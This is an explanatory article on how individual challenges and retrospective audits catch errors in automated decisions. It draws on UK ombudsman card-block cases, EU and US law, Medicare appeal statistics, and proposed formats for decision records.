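# Retrospective auditing of automated decisions and the individual's right to challenge them

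## What automated decisions, individual challenges and audits are

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person or their affairs, either alone or with a human involved in name only. Governments and companies use automated decisions in welfare, housing, credit, immigration and recruitment. The decision subject is the person the decision affects, and the operator is the organisation that uses the software to make decisions.

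Some automated decisions are wrong, and there are two main ways to find this out afterwards. In an individual challenge, which researchers also call contestation, the person a decision was made about asks for it to be reviewed and, if it was wrong, changed. In a retrospective audit, someone other than the decision-makers systematically reviews many decisions, whether or not anyone has complained.

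Definitions of an automated decision differ in how much human involvement they allow. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) includes any decision that uses an automated process, even if a human relies only partly on the software's output. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, applies its stricter rules only to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The definition above falls between the two. It counts a decision as automated if a clerk approves every output unread, but not if the clerk weighs the output against other evidence.

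### A blocked card payment

A bank's fraud model routinely makes automated decisions. When a customer pays by card, the model compares the payment with patterns from earlier transactions and estimates how likely it is to be fraudulent. If the estimate passes a threshold, the bank blocks the payment without an employee reviewing it first. The bank is the operator and the cardholder is the decision subject.

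Disputes about such blocks reach the Financial Ombudsman Service, the British body that settles complaints against financial firms and publishes its decisions under reference numbers. *DRN-5529390* concerns a Halifax credit card. On 13 February 2025 Halifax's system stopped one of several payments by the account holder's wife. Halifax texted the account holder, and the payment went through after he confirmed it was genuine. He still complained, asking why the system had picked out that payment. The ombudsman accepted that the flag was an error but rejected the complaint because a cautious system will stop some genuine payments.

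So a decision can be an error without being anyone's fault. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) offers definitions that explain how this can happen. For a card payment, let y be 1 if the payment really is fraudulent and 0 if it is genuine, let x be the payment's features (amount, shop, place), and let τ be the bank's threshold.

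- The decision that fits the facts is d* = y: block fraud, let everything else through.
- The decision that the features warrant is d(x) = 1 (block) if p(x) > τ and 0 otherwise, where p(x) is the true probability of fraud for payments with those features.
- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ and 0 otherwise, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data that the bank holds, which may contain mistakes.

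Suppose a bank blocks every payment that its model gives more than a 10 per cent chance of fraud. If the model correctly gives 100 payments a 12 per cent chance each, the bank blocks all 100, although about 88 are genuine. For those 88 customers the decision does not fit the facts, even though the model worked as the bank intended. If the model instead gives 12 per cent to a payment whose true chance is 1 per cent, the model or its data are at fault. Cardholders can usually say whether a payment was theirs, but checking whether the model's 12 per cent is accurate takes a great many payments.

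In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5785219*, the ombudsman sided with a customer of Halifax. Halifax had allowed a recurring payment of about £5 for many months, then blocked it when it rose to about £5.50. The ombudsman found that such a small increase did not make the payment a serious risk, and Halifax had to pay the customer £100.

### Three times to check a decision

People can check a system's decisions before it goes into use, while it is deciding, or afterwards. Cobbe and colleagues cite a similar division by Wieringa, who calls the stages of an algorithmic system's life *ex ante*, *in medias res* and *ex post*.

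Checks before use include impact assessments and tests on data with known answers. According to Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), the error rate in such a test is a reliable guide to the error rate in service if the test set is large enough and the cases in service come from the same distribution. The second condition holds poorly for fraud, because criminals change their methods and banks keep updating their systems in response. Figures from a test before launch therefore go out of date.

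A check during the decision can catch an error before it does harm. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool for recruitment software with two modes. In inline mode, it tests each decision as the software makes it and sends suspect rejections to a human before they become final. In batch mode, it runs the same test on all the decisions from a given period and gives an auditor a ranked list of the doubtful ones. A human check delays the decision, so it suits a rejection that a recruiter can hold back for a day better than a payment that a customer is waiting for at a till.

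Individual challenges and retrospective audits both come after the decision. Halifax's text message also came after the decision, though only just, because the bank had already stopped the payment when it asked about it.

### What separates a challenge from an audit

A challenge is started by the person the decision is about. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and used them to identify the steps in a challenge. The person has to learn that a decision was made and can be contested, get some information about it, find out how to have it reviewed, and wait for the outcome. If they give up at any step, the decision stands. Some submitters objected that this puts too much of the burden on the people harmed, and asked for audits and independent oversight as well.

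A regulator, an outside firm or the operator's own audit team can start an audit without waiting for a complaint. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders trust internal audits less, partly because organisations rarely share the results.

A challenge is also limited to one person's case. The Halifax customer was unhappy with the bank's fraud system in general, but the Financial Ombudsman Service replied that it could consider only the effect on him. An audit covers the system's record across many people, where patterns appear that no single decision reveals. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of iTutorGroup, a company whose hiring software filtered out older applicants. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could prove this because it could compare the software's output across applicants, and the case ended in a $365,000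 settlement in 2023. But averages can hide discrimination against an individual. Huang and Grote point out that a model can perform similarly for every demographic group and still discriminate against one particular person. They also note that the burden of proof in a challenge falls on the decision subject, who has to find the error, whereas developers and operators have to show that a model as a whole is reliable.

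A successful challenge helps whoever brought it. The £100 for the £5.50 payment went to one customer, and the ombudsman did not order Halifax to look for others. An audit can help people who never complained, if somebody acts on its findings.

In 2020 Bank of America had contracts with 12 US states to pay unemployment and other benefits onto prepaid cards. When cardholders reported payments they had not made, the bank at first investigated, for instance by comparing the place of the transaction with the cardholder's home. From 28 September 2020 it ran the reports through an automated filter. The filter automatically rejected any report that met one of three indicators, and for most of the period the bank also froze the card account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, set out these findings in its *Consent Order* (2022), which the bank accepted without admitting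 or denying them. According to the order, the bank relied on the filter alone to reject claims from more than 100,000 cardholders.

Individual challenge had more or less broken down for Californians with frozen accounts, who spent hours a day on the phone. Until March 2021 the bank generally sent them to a state agency to prove their identity again, and in August 2020 that agency was resolving 1 per cent of its incoming calls. The bank made an exception only for people whose hardship complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or legal aid group, or the media.

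The regulators reviewed a whole class of past decisions from outside, though they did not call their investigation an audit, and the remedy covered the whole class. According to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, the bank had to repay the money it had wrongly denied, add a lump sum for the harm caused by the frozen accounts, and offer affected customers an individual review for anything further. The order came on 14 July 2022, 13 months after the bank stopped relying on the filter alone. By then some cardholders had faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car.

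Reviewing old decisions doesn't in itself protect people, either. The bank also ran its filter over more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. It was deciding its own cases again by a cruder method, and the CFPB found this abusive.

### Explaining, tracing and changing a decision

Explanation means saying why a decision came out as it did. Traceability means being able to find out why, by following the decision back through the data, software and people that produced it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and choices lay behind a system's behaviour at a given time, and *Outlining Traceability* (2021) extends it to how the system came about and for what purpose. Contestation means being able to change the result. In the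 card disputes, some of these are repeatedly present without the others.

TSB repeatedly declined one customer's online payments in November and December 2025. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6278125* records that the bank knew the reason and showed it to the ombudsman in confidence. The decision was therefore traceable, but the customer never learned the reason, so he had nothing specific to argue against, and he lost his complaint.

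NatWest had the opposite problem when an adviser explained a decision without tracing its cause. In October 2023 the bank blocked a customer's attempts to buy from a high-street retailer's website, and the adviser offered him several possible reasons on live chat, including limits on debit card payments. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4746399* shows that these limits were not the cause. NatWest gave the real reason only after the ombudsman had provisionally found against it. The bank feared that fraudsters had targeted the retailer, so it had temporarily stopped its customers from paying on that site. The block was therefore a general rule about one retailer, not a score for this payment. The correct explanation did not overturn the block, which the ombudsman declined to interfere with, but the ombudsman awarded £75 for the unhelpful advice.

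The Halifax customer who answered a text message got his payment released without an explanation. His reply would have worked even if Halifax had kept no record of what triggered the flag. The ombudsman did not expect the bank to tell him what the trigger was, because a customer who knows how to avoid the flag could pass that on to a fraudster.

Sometimes even the operator cannot find out why an automated decision was made. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5971869* concerns a Lloyds customer whose card kept failing at an online retailer. The bank established that it had not blocked the payments and concluded that the card network had declined them. The network does not send the bank detailed reasons.

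Recourse is different from contestation. Freiesleben and colleagues use "recourse" for advice on what to change about yourself to get a different decision, such as telling a customer to warn the bank before travelling. This advice treats the block as correct and works around it, whereas a customer who contests the block claims it was wrong.

### Reviewability

Cobbe and colleagues argue that research has focused too much on explaining models, and that many problems start in a system's purpose or how an organisation uses it. They propose reviewability, which means that operators should keep records that let others assess both single decisions and the whole process behind them.

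The idea comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A court reviewing such a decision asks whether the process was lawful, and generally not whether the outcome was right. A lawful process requires, among other things, that the decision-maker considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, got the facts right, and avoided even the appearance of bias. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, so this kind of review cannot depend on stated reasons. Courts developed it to deal with human decision-making, which is also opaque.

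On this approach, someone reviewing a card block would look at which factors the bank chose to feed into the fraud model, what data the bank trained it on, what went in for this payment and what the bank did with the result. They could also examine the earlier decision to buy or build the system. They would not have to understand the model's inner workings. Cobbe and colleagues insist that records capture what really happened, because daily practice drifts away from written procedures. They also insist that operators should not record everything, since too much data can hide the relevant facts and compromise the privacy of the people it describes.

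An ombudsman can use the same records to review one payment as a regulator uses to review a million. The records do not give either of them the power to change anything, and Cobbe and colleagues accept that transparency is of limited use without separate mechanisms of accountability and control.

### Can audits replace challenges?

Even a successful challenge may come too late. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5752332* concerns a man who went to collect a hire car at an airport abroad on 21 May 2025 and found that Tesco Bank had blocked his card. The bank's procedure for that type of block was to phone the customer within 48 to 72 hours. He rebooked on another card, which he said cost an extra £227.39, and got the block lifted the next day by contacting the bank himself. Two months later, in the Ombudsman's *DRN-5956606*, HSBC declined a customer's payment to a travel agency and he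 missed his flight. HSBC, too, unblocked the card the next day.

An audit would have come even later, too late to put either man in his car or on his plane, but it might have shown that a bank was stopping too many travellers and spared the next one the same trouble. Audits can find errors that individuals miss, and some systems decide too fast for anyone to object in time. How far can audits replace individual challenges?

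## How an individual challenges a decision, and which errors this reaches

How far an audit can replace a challenge depends partly on what a challenge can achieve. Suppose a British lender's software refuses someone a loan because their credit file wrongly lists a missed payment. To get the refusal reversed, the applicant has to complete every step of a challenge, from finding out that software made the decision to seeing the lender act on the new result.

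Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows decisions like this one, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. But the operator must give people information about the decision, let them put their side, provide a human reviewer if they ask for one, and let them contest the result. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains what each duty involves.

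### Notice and reasons

Nobody can challenge a decision they don't know about. After a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) recommended in *Challenging the Machine* that US government agencies give two kinds of notice. An agency should tell the public before it adopts a system, so that people can object before the system harms many of them. It should also tell each person that software decided or helped decide their case, and what they would have to show to get the decision changed.

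People are least likely to learn of an automated decision when the software works in the background. A job applicant whom a program ranks 300th may hear nothing, or may get a rejection signed by a manager, and has no reason to suspect that a program was involved. A loan applicant receives a refusal, and under the ICO's guidance the lender must explain at that point how to challenge it.

The lender must also give reasons for the refusal. The ICO expects these to concern the particular decision, so the lender cannot just repeat the general description in its privacy notice. An applicant might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The lender should also say whether another organisation's data influenced the result. In the example, these details would lead the applicant to the credit file and the missed payment, whereas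 a reason such as "poor credit history" might not.

Some operators withhold reasons to avoid helping fraudsters, as TSB did with its customer's blocked payments. Others have bought a score from another company and don't know how it was calculated. Landau and colleagues accept that if a government agency cannot justify a result in terms the person understands, advocates may need experts to help them examine the system's methods, code and data. Few people who have just lost a benefit can pay for such an examination.

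### Submission, review and correction

Once the applicant knows the reason, they can send the lender a bank statement showing the payment arrived on time. The ICO says people must be able to supply information the operator missed.

Many people never appeal a decision. Landau and colleagues point out that people on low incomes often cannot afford a lawyer, that free legal services have little capacity, and that an appeal can mean confusing paperwork and time away from work or from caring for someone. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, the US Supreme Court held that a hearing must suit the capacities and circumstances of the people being heard. That principle binds government agencies but not private lenders.

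Next, someone has to review the decision. The ICO distinguishes this "human intervention" from the "human involvement" that may occur before the operator decides. The reviewer needs training, all the data the system used, the person's new evidence and the authority to change the result. A reviewer who sees only the score will probably repeat the decision. Landau and colleagues add that the operator must be able to reproduce the decision when the challenge arrives. An operator cannot do this if it has updated its model without keeping a copy of the old version.

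The ICO does not count spot checks as human intervention, because the affected person does not start them. A British lender therefore cannot meet its duty to provide human intervention by auditing its own refusals, however thoroughly.

The lender has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex or the person has made several. Someone who needed the loan to buy a house may have missed the chance to buy it by then.

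If the review succeeds, the lender changes its decision, but the false entry stays in the credit file, where other lenders will see it. The applicant has to ask the credit agency separately to correct it. The ICO recommends that operators analyse the results of their reviews, since frequent reversals may mean the system is faulty.

### European Union law

In the EU, the right to contest an automated decision comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, which prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 22(3), an operator that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable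 safeguards.

It was unclear how Article 22 of the GDPR applied when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Without this ruling, an applicant might have got no useful information from either company, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making the decision and the lender would not have known how the score was calculated.

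*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a mobile phone company that refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her finances as too weak. The court held that people in her position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the operator actually applied to their data. The operator may be able to meet this duty by telling the person how much different data about them would have changed the result. It can't simply provide a complex formula, since most people could not use it. If the operator objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the operator's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

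Such an explanation is hard to give when the software is a large language model, because no one can tell from the model which facts counted and by how much. The model can write out reasons for a refusal, but those reasons may not be what produced it, so a customer may disprove reasons that had no effect on the decision. The Dutch data protection authority discussed how to explain decisions made with such models in a 2026 draft.

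As of December 2026 the EU has not amended Article 22, though it may do so soon. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It also objected to the proposal's looser test of when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract, which an operator could pass even if a human could have made the same decision.

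The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the first change and largely accepted the second. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the new structure from the Council's text. In April, the Council's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) confirmed that the compromise kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. But a recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the law, would still let an operator call automation necessary even when other ways of deciding exist.

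The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It cannot begin talks with the European Parliament until the Parliament has a position too. The German news site netzpolitik.org expects that in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

The package could also affect how people obtain evidence. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would let an operator refuse a request for personal data as excessive if it can demonstrate that the requester has an abusive intention. Offering to withdraw the request in return for some benefit is one example. The draft adds that repeated requests are not automatically excessive, and a decision subject who keeps asking because the first answers were useless would rely on that sentence.

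Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. A person can ask the operator what role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act lists the high-risk uses, which include employment, education and essential services. The right is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR in that it also covers decisions a human makes with the system's help. It does not entitle the person to a review or a different result.

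The article will have little effect for another year. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on that list, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026). The Council adopted the amendments on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. The postponement also affects notice, because Article 26(11) of the Act requires operators to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

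### California and Colorado

Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The rules apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. People can opt out and have their case decided another way, but a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

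An opt-out keeps the software away from a person's case altogether, while an appeal leaves the decision in force until the person notices the mistake and complains. A business that expects few appeals will probably find it cheaper to offer appeals than opt-outs.

Colorado's SB 26-189 requires human review of an adverse decision only "to the extent commercially reasonable". That wording makes the right depend on what review costs the operator, and this cost is highest relative to the value of each decision when decisions are numerous and small. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a person who doesn't get a review cannot sue under it.

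In September 2026 Colorado had not yet settled which decisions its rules would cover. One proposed standard treats the software's output as a minor factor if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. AFSA (2026), an American trade association of consumer lenders, replied that in high-volume lending the independent factor is often a fixed policy, such as a minimum credit score, and seldom a human's analysis of the case. If Colorado accepts this argument, a refusal that no human considered could fall outside the rules. Under the SCHUFA judgment, Article 22 applies when a lender turns people down for a low score, because the lender is drawing strongly on the score.

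### How many people appeal

Good figures on challenges to automated decisions are scarce. American health insurance offers a large-scale comparison, though many of the decisions there are not automated and the statistics do not separate those that are. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the federal programme for older and some disabled Americans. Nearly all their members need prior authorization for some services, meaning the insurer must approve the treatment before it will pay.

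Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, according to an analysis of the insurers' reports to the government by the health policy organisation KFF (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

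People appealed about 470,000 denials and left about 3.6 million unchallenged. The appeals reversed about 380,000 denials in whole or in part. If q is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, about 3.63 million × q wrong denials were left standing. The value of q is unknown, so the table tries several. It counts every successful appeal as a corrected error and every failed appeal as a correct denial.

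| | If q is 10% | If q is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials reversed on appeal | 381,000 | 381,000 |
| Wrong denials left standing | 363,000 | 1,451,000 |
| Share of all wrong denials that people appealed | 51% | 21% |
| Share of all correct denials that people appealed | 2.7% | 4.0% |

Both columns match the published figures exactly, with 11.5 per cent of denials appealed and 80.7 per cent of appeals successful. In the first column, about half of wrongly denied patients appeal, and in the second about a fifth do. The success rate covers only the denials that somebody chose to appeal, so it cannot show which column is closer to the truth. Applying the 80.7 per cent to the remaining denials, which gives 2.9 million further errors, assumes that people choose at random which denials to appeal.

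Appealed denials almost certainly differ from unappealed ones, but it is hard to say which group has the higher error rate. If doctors appeal only when they have a strong case, errors will be less common among the unappealed denials. If the sickest and poorest patients give up, many strong cases will go unappealed. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, patients or suppliers appealed 1.5 per cent of denials for certain medical equipment in 2022 and won 63.9 per cent of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6 per cent and won 26.3 per cent. This fits with people appealing the strongest cases first. But among the large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6 per cent) and the lowest success rate (51.0 per cent). Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so it may be a special case.

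A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. In that case the denial was reasonable given the information the insurer had, but it didn't fit the patient's condition and still delayed treatment.

The success rate also depends on who conducts the review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans bought on the federal government's insurance marketplace. These figures cover only non-urgent requests, so the 67 per cent does not show a fall from the previous year's 80.7 per cent.

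In Medicare Advantage, unlike the other two programmes, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its denial on appeal. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review the first appeal more carefully. A lower success rate in the other programmes may therefore reflect less careful reviews rather than better original denials.

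Insurers now have to publish such percentages every year, but not the number of appeals behind them. An insurer that reports a success rate of 0 per cent may have rejected every appeal or received none. Estimating q requires rechecking a sample of the unappealed denials, as a reviewer of Michigan's computer-generated fraud findings could do.

### Which errors a person can find

Even people who appeal can see only some kinds of error. Landau and colleagues list several sources of wrong decisions. The data about the person may be false, incomplete or irrelevant. The software may not reflect the law or policy it is supposed to apply. Its developers may have trained it on biased or inaccurate data, or a clerk may have misread its output. A system that works with probabilities will also get some cases wrong even if everyone has done their job.

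False data is the easiest of these errors for an individual to challenge. The loan applicant knows about the payment, has proof of it and needs no knowledge of statistics. The same goes for a patient whose doctor left a test result out of the request. In such cases the person or their doctor knows something the operator does not. An auditor working from the operator's records would probably miss the mistake, because it is in the records themselves.

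A rule that misstates the law is harder to spot, because the person would have to learn what the rule was and compare it with the law, which usually takes a lawyer or an adviser. But once one person has shown that the rule is wrong, that finding holds for everyone the operator applied it to.

When the training data is biased, the person's own file may still be accurate. Suppose the lender's model gives too little weight to self-employment income. A self-employed applicant who receives a full list of the data used will find nothing to correct. The explanation that the court described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* could show that a salary of the same size would have led to approval. That is a reason for suspicion, but the lender can answer that self-employed borrowers default more often, and the applicant would need other people's loan records to test that claim.

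People rarely challenge errors in their own favour. In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full, and the patients had no reason to appeal. If some of those approvals were mistakes, the appeal figures don't show them. An operator that corrected its system using appeals alone would learn of wrongful denials but not wrongful approvals, and could gradually make the system too lenient.

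Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may mean the system should be redesigned or withdrawn. A low rate is less informative, because people also fail to challenge decisions when they have had no notice, no reasons or no time to respond.

### The case for a right to contest

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should have a right to challenge AI decisions, though a government might prefer to spend the money on audits if challenges miss so many errors. They observed that US proposals for regulating AI concentrated on checks before launch and on oversight of whole systems, and they called for an individual right as well. They modelled it on due process, the principle that an authority must treat people fairly when it takes something from them. In the United States this principle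 mainly restrains the government, but Kaminski and Urban would extend its values to decisions by private companies.

Catching errors is only part of the case for a right to contest decisions. As *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises it, the right also supports fairness and consistency, and makes a system and its results more legitimate. An audit does little for legitimacy, because a loan applicant who learns that the lender's error rate is 2 per cent still has not had anyone listen to their account of a missed payment.

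Kaminski and Urban describe four models of contestation, each with an example in existing law. The models differ in two ways. A contestation *rule* fixes details such as deadlines and the form of a complaint in advance, while a contestation *standard* states that people may contest a decision and leaves the details to later decision-makers. A *procedural* model provides only a process, while a *substantive* model also establishes the grounds on which a person can win.

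| | Procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | US notice-and-takedown process for online copyright claims | US law on disputed credit card charges |
| Standard | GDPR right to contest automated decisions | EU "right to be forgotten" by search engines |

Whether the right to challenge is set out as a standard or a rule affects how many people complete the process. Under a standard, operators largely design the process and can make it slow or confusing. A rule with fixed deadlines gives them less room to do this, though it may not suit some kinds of decision. Without substantive grounds for a challenge, a person can receive a prompt, polite review and still lose, because no criteria define what would make the decision wrong.

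The main objection to contestation, raised by some people in the Australian consultation on AI ethics, is that it puts the burden on those harmed. The burden is heaviest for the people least able to challenge a decision, often just after they have lost the money or care they depend on. The prior-authorization figures support this objection. Nearly nine in ten denials went unappealed, even though the patients usually had a doctor who knew the medical grounds and could appeal for them. A person refused a flat by a tenant-screening program has no one comparable to appeal on their behalf.

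Better design can make decisions easier to challenge. Landau and colleagues want governments to simplify their appeals, explain them more clearly, and test with real cases whether people can use them before a system goes live. They also want agencies to plan how they would abandon a system that turns out not to be contestable enough. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* goes further, arguing that the burden of proof should move from the decision subject to the operator. That would help the self-employed loan applicant, who cannot see other people's records, but it would not help anyone who never files a challenge unless the operator also had to justify decisions that nobody had questioned.

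## What a decision record must contain

An operator that has to justify a decision months later depends on what it stored at the time. The decision record is the information it stored about that one decision. The audit log contains these records in order, together with system events such as software updates. A reviewer handling one complaint and an auditor checking a million payments both start with the log.

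### One blocked payment, field by field

Suppose a bank's fraud model blocks a genuine £84.20 payment to an online garden shop. The table shows a possible record of the block. For each field, the last column gives a question that nobody could answer if the bank left that field out.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:03:07 | Which rules and data applied at that moment? |
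| Inputs | £84.20; shop new to this customer; address changed two days ago | What did the bank believe about the payment? |
| Data sources | Card network, customer file, outside device check | Who supplied a false input and has to correct it? |
| Versions | Fraud model 8.2, rule set 41 | Which system decided, and whom else did it affect? |
| Score and threshold | 0.12; block above 0.10 | Did the block come from the model's estimate or from a strict threshold? |
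| Output | Payment blocked, card still active | What exactly did the bank do? |
| Reasons given | Text message mentioning a "security check" | Did the customer know what to dispute? |
| Human action | None before the block | Did anyone consider the case? |
| Later events | Customer confirms at 14:06; bank releases payment at 14:07 | Was the block wrong, and did the bank put it right? |

The inputs need the most care. A bank can save space by storing a link to the customer's file instead of copying the values, but the file changes. If the customer corrects a wrong address in April, anyone who follows the link in May will see the corrected address, not the one that led the model to flag the customer in March. Other inputs, such as the number of payments in the past hour, exist only while the model is running. A bank that doesn't save them has to recalculate them from other records, which may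 no longer be possible.

The version field would have helped the NatWest customer whose adviser guessed at card limits when the real cause was a temporary rule about one retailer. If the adviser had seen the name of that rule, they could have ruled out card limits at once. The bank can also use the version field to find other customers affected by a fault. For example, if model 8.2 turns out to be faulty, the bank can list every payment the model blocked.

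In the notation of the first section, the record holds the bank's data x̃, the model's estimate p̂(x̃), the threshold τ and the decision d̂(x̃). It cannot hold y, whether the payment was fraudulent, because nobody knows that yet. The customer's reply supplies y three minutes later, so the record must link to later events. If the customer gives up and pays in cash, the bank may never find out.

A decision record needs a separate field for the reasons given to the person affected, because they can differ from the actual cause of the decision. If a bank stores only the model's score, a reviewer will see why the model blocked a payment but not that the customer received a misleading explanation.

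### The Decision Trace Schema

These details may be scattered across several systems, with the model's software logging the score, another program logging the rules, and a third monitoring the servers. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this the "fragmented trace problem" and proposes a format, the Decision Event Schema, that collects everything about one decision in a single record. The schema has six groups of fields, each designed to guard against one way records lose their value.

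| Group | What it records | How the evidence decays |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | What triggered the decision; inputs with their sources and versions | Logged inputs stop matching the real ones |
| Decision logic | Rules applied, model and score, how they combined, output | The live system changes but its description does not |
| Decision boundary | Other systems that fed into the decision or rely on it | New connections between systems go unlogged |
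| Quality indicators | Confidence, missing or stale data, risk level | Staff under pressure stop maintaining the measures |
| Human override | Who changed the result, from what to what, why, and how quickly | Overrides become routine and nobody reviews them |
| Temporal metadata | Time, sequence number, protection against tampering, retention period | The true outcome emerges long after the decision |

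Solozobov searched four research databases for existing formats with a published, machine-readable definition and found more than 25. No single format covered models, rules, connections between systems and human oversight. Most serve one purpose. W3C PROV-DM, a standard for tracing data, can show where an input came from but has no place for a human override. The decision log of Open Policy Agent, open-source software that applies written policies, comes closest. It stores the policy, the input and the result, but not a model's score, the origin of each input or any human override.

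No source in the survey treated the connections between systems as something to record in their own right. The Lloyds customer whose card kept failing ran into this gap. A better format would only partly have helped him. The bank could have recorded that the card network declined the payment, but not why, because the network never sent its reasons.

Solozobov chose the criteria for the comparison and then designed the format that meets them, so the format predictably comes out ahead. Solozobov has not measured how fast a working version runs, and the speed figures are estimates from tests of other systems.

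The minimum record also contains much less than the six groups suggest. Its ten required fields are the schema version, an identifier, the decision type, the logic type, the output, whether a human overrode it, the time, a sequence number, a link to the previous record that helps reveal tampering, and the level of detail. A bank could fill in all ten without storing the amount, the shop, the model version or the score.

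Solozobov proposes three levels of detail, with the lightest records taking 200 to 500 bytes and the fullest 5 to 20 kilobytes. Routine decisions would get the lightest record, and operators would store more when the stakes are high, the model is unsure or the system raises an alert. This works badly for some errors, because a model that receives false data can be confident and wrong. If the decision also looks low-risk, the bank will keep almost nothing about it.

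Storage is a weak reason for keeping only short records. For a bank that handles 10 million card payments a day, records of 20 kilobytes each would fill about 73 terabytes a year, compared with about 2 terabytes for records of 500 bytes. Writing full records fast enough is harder than storing them, and some systems lose records under heavy load.

The format has no field for the reasons the customer received or for how to challenge the block. An operator could add a complaint afterwards, since the format stores later events as separate records linked to the unchanged original. When a machine-learning model makes the decision, the record shows the input, the model version and the output, but not how the model produced that output. Solozobov accepts that operators would need separate tools to explain these decisions as the GDPR requires.

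### When a record is good enough

A decision record with every field filled in is still useless if the entries are stock phrases. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) defines a record as sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, tell how far it reaches, work it out again (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it.

Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. The test for including a question is to leave its answer out and see whether a reader loses one of the uses. The card record above already covers five: what someone asserted, on what material the decision rested, who or what decided, under which rule, and with what result. The other five are easier to overlook. For the blocked payment, the answers might be:

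- **Why was the matter not already settled?** The model estimated a 12 per cent chance of fraud, and nobody had proof either way.
- **What does the decision not establish?** It does not establish that the cardholder or the shop is dishonest. Another bank that sees a fraud flag might assume it does.
- **What must stay true for it to hold?** The customer has not confirmed the payment. Once he does, the reason for the block is gone.
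- **Can someone work it out again?** Yes, with model 8.2, rule set 41 and the stored inputs.
- **Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it?** The customer can reply to the text, then complain to the bank, then go to the ombudsman.

Software can test some of these requirements. Brandes defines four automatic checks: that the record has the right structure, that it includes the fields its subject area requires, that the important answers aren't blank, and that the parts agree with one another. For example, the last check would reject a record that cites evidence dated after the decision.

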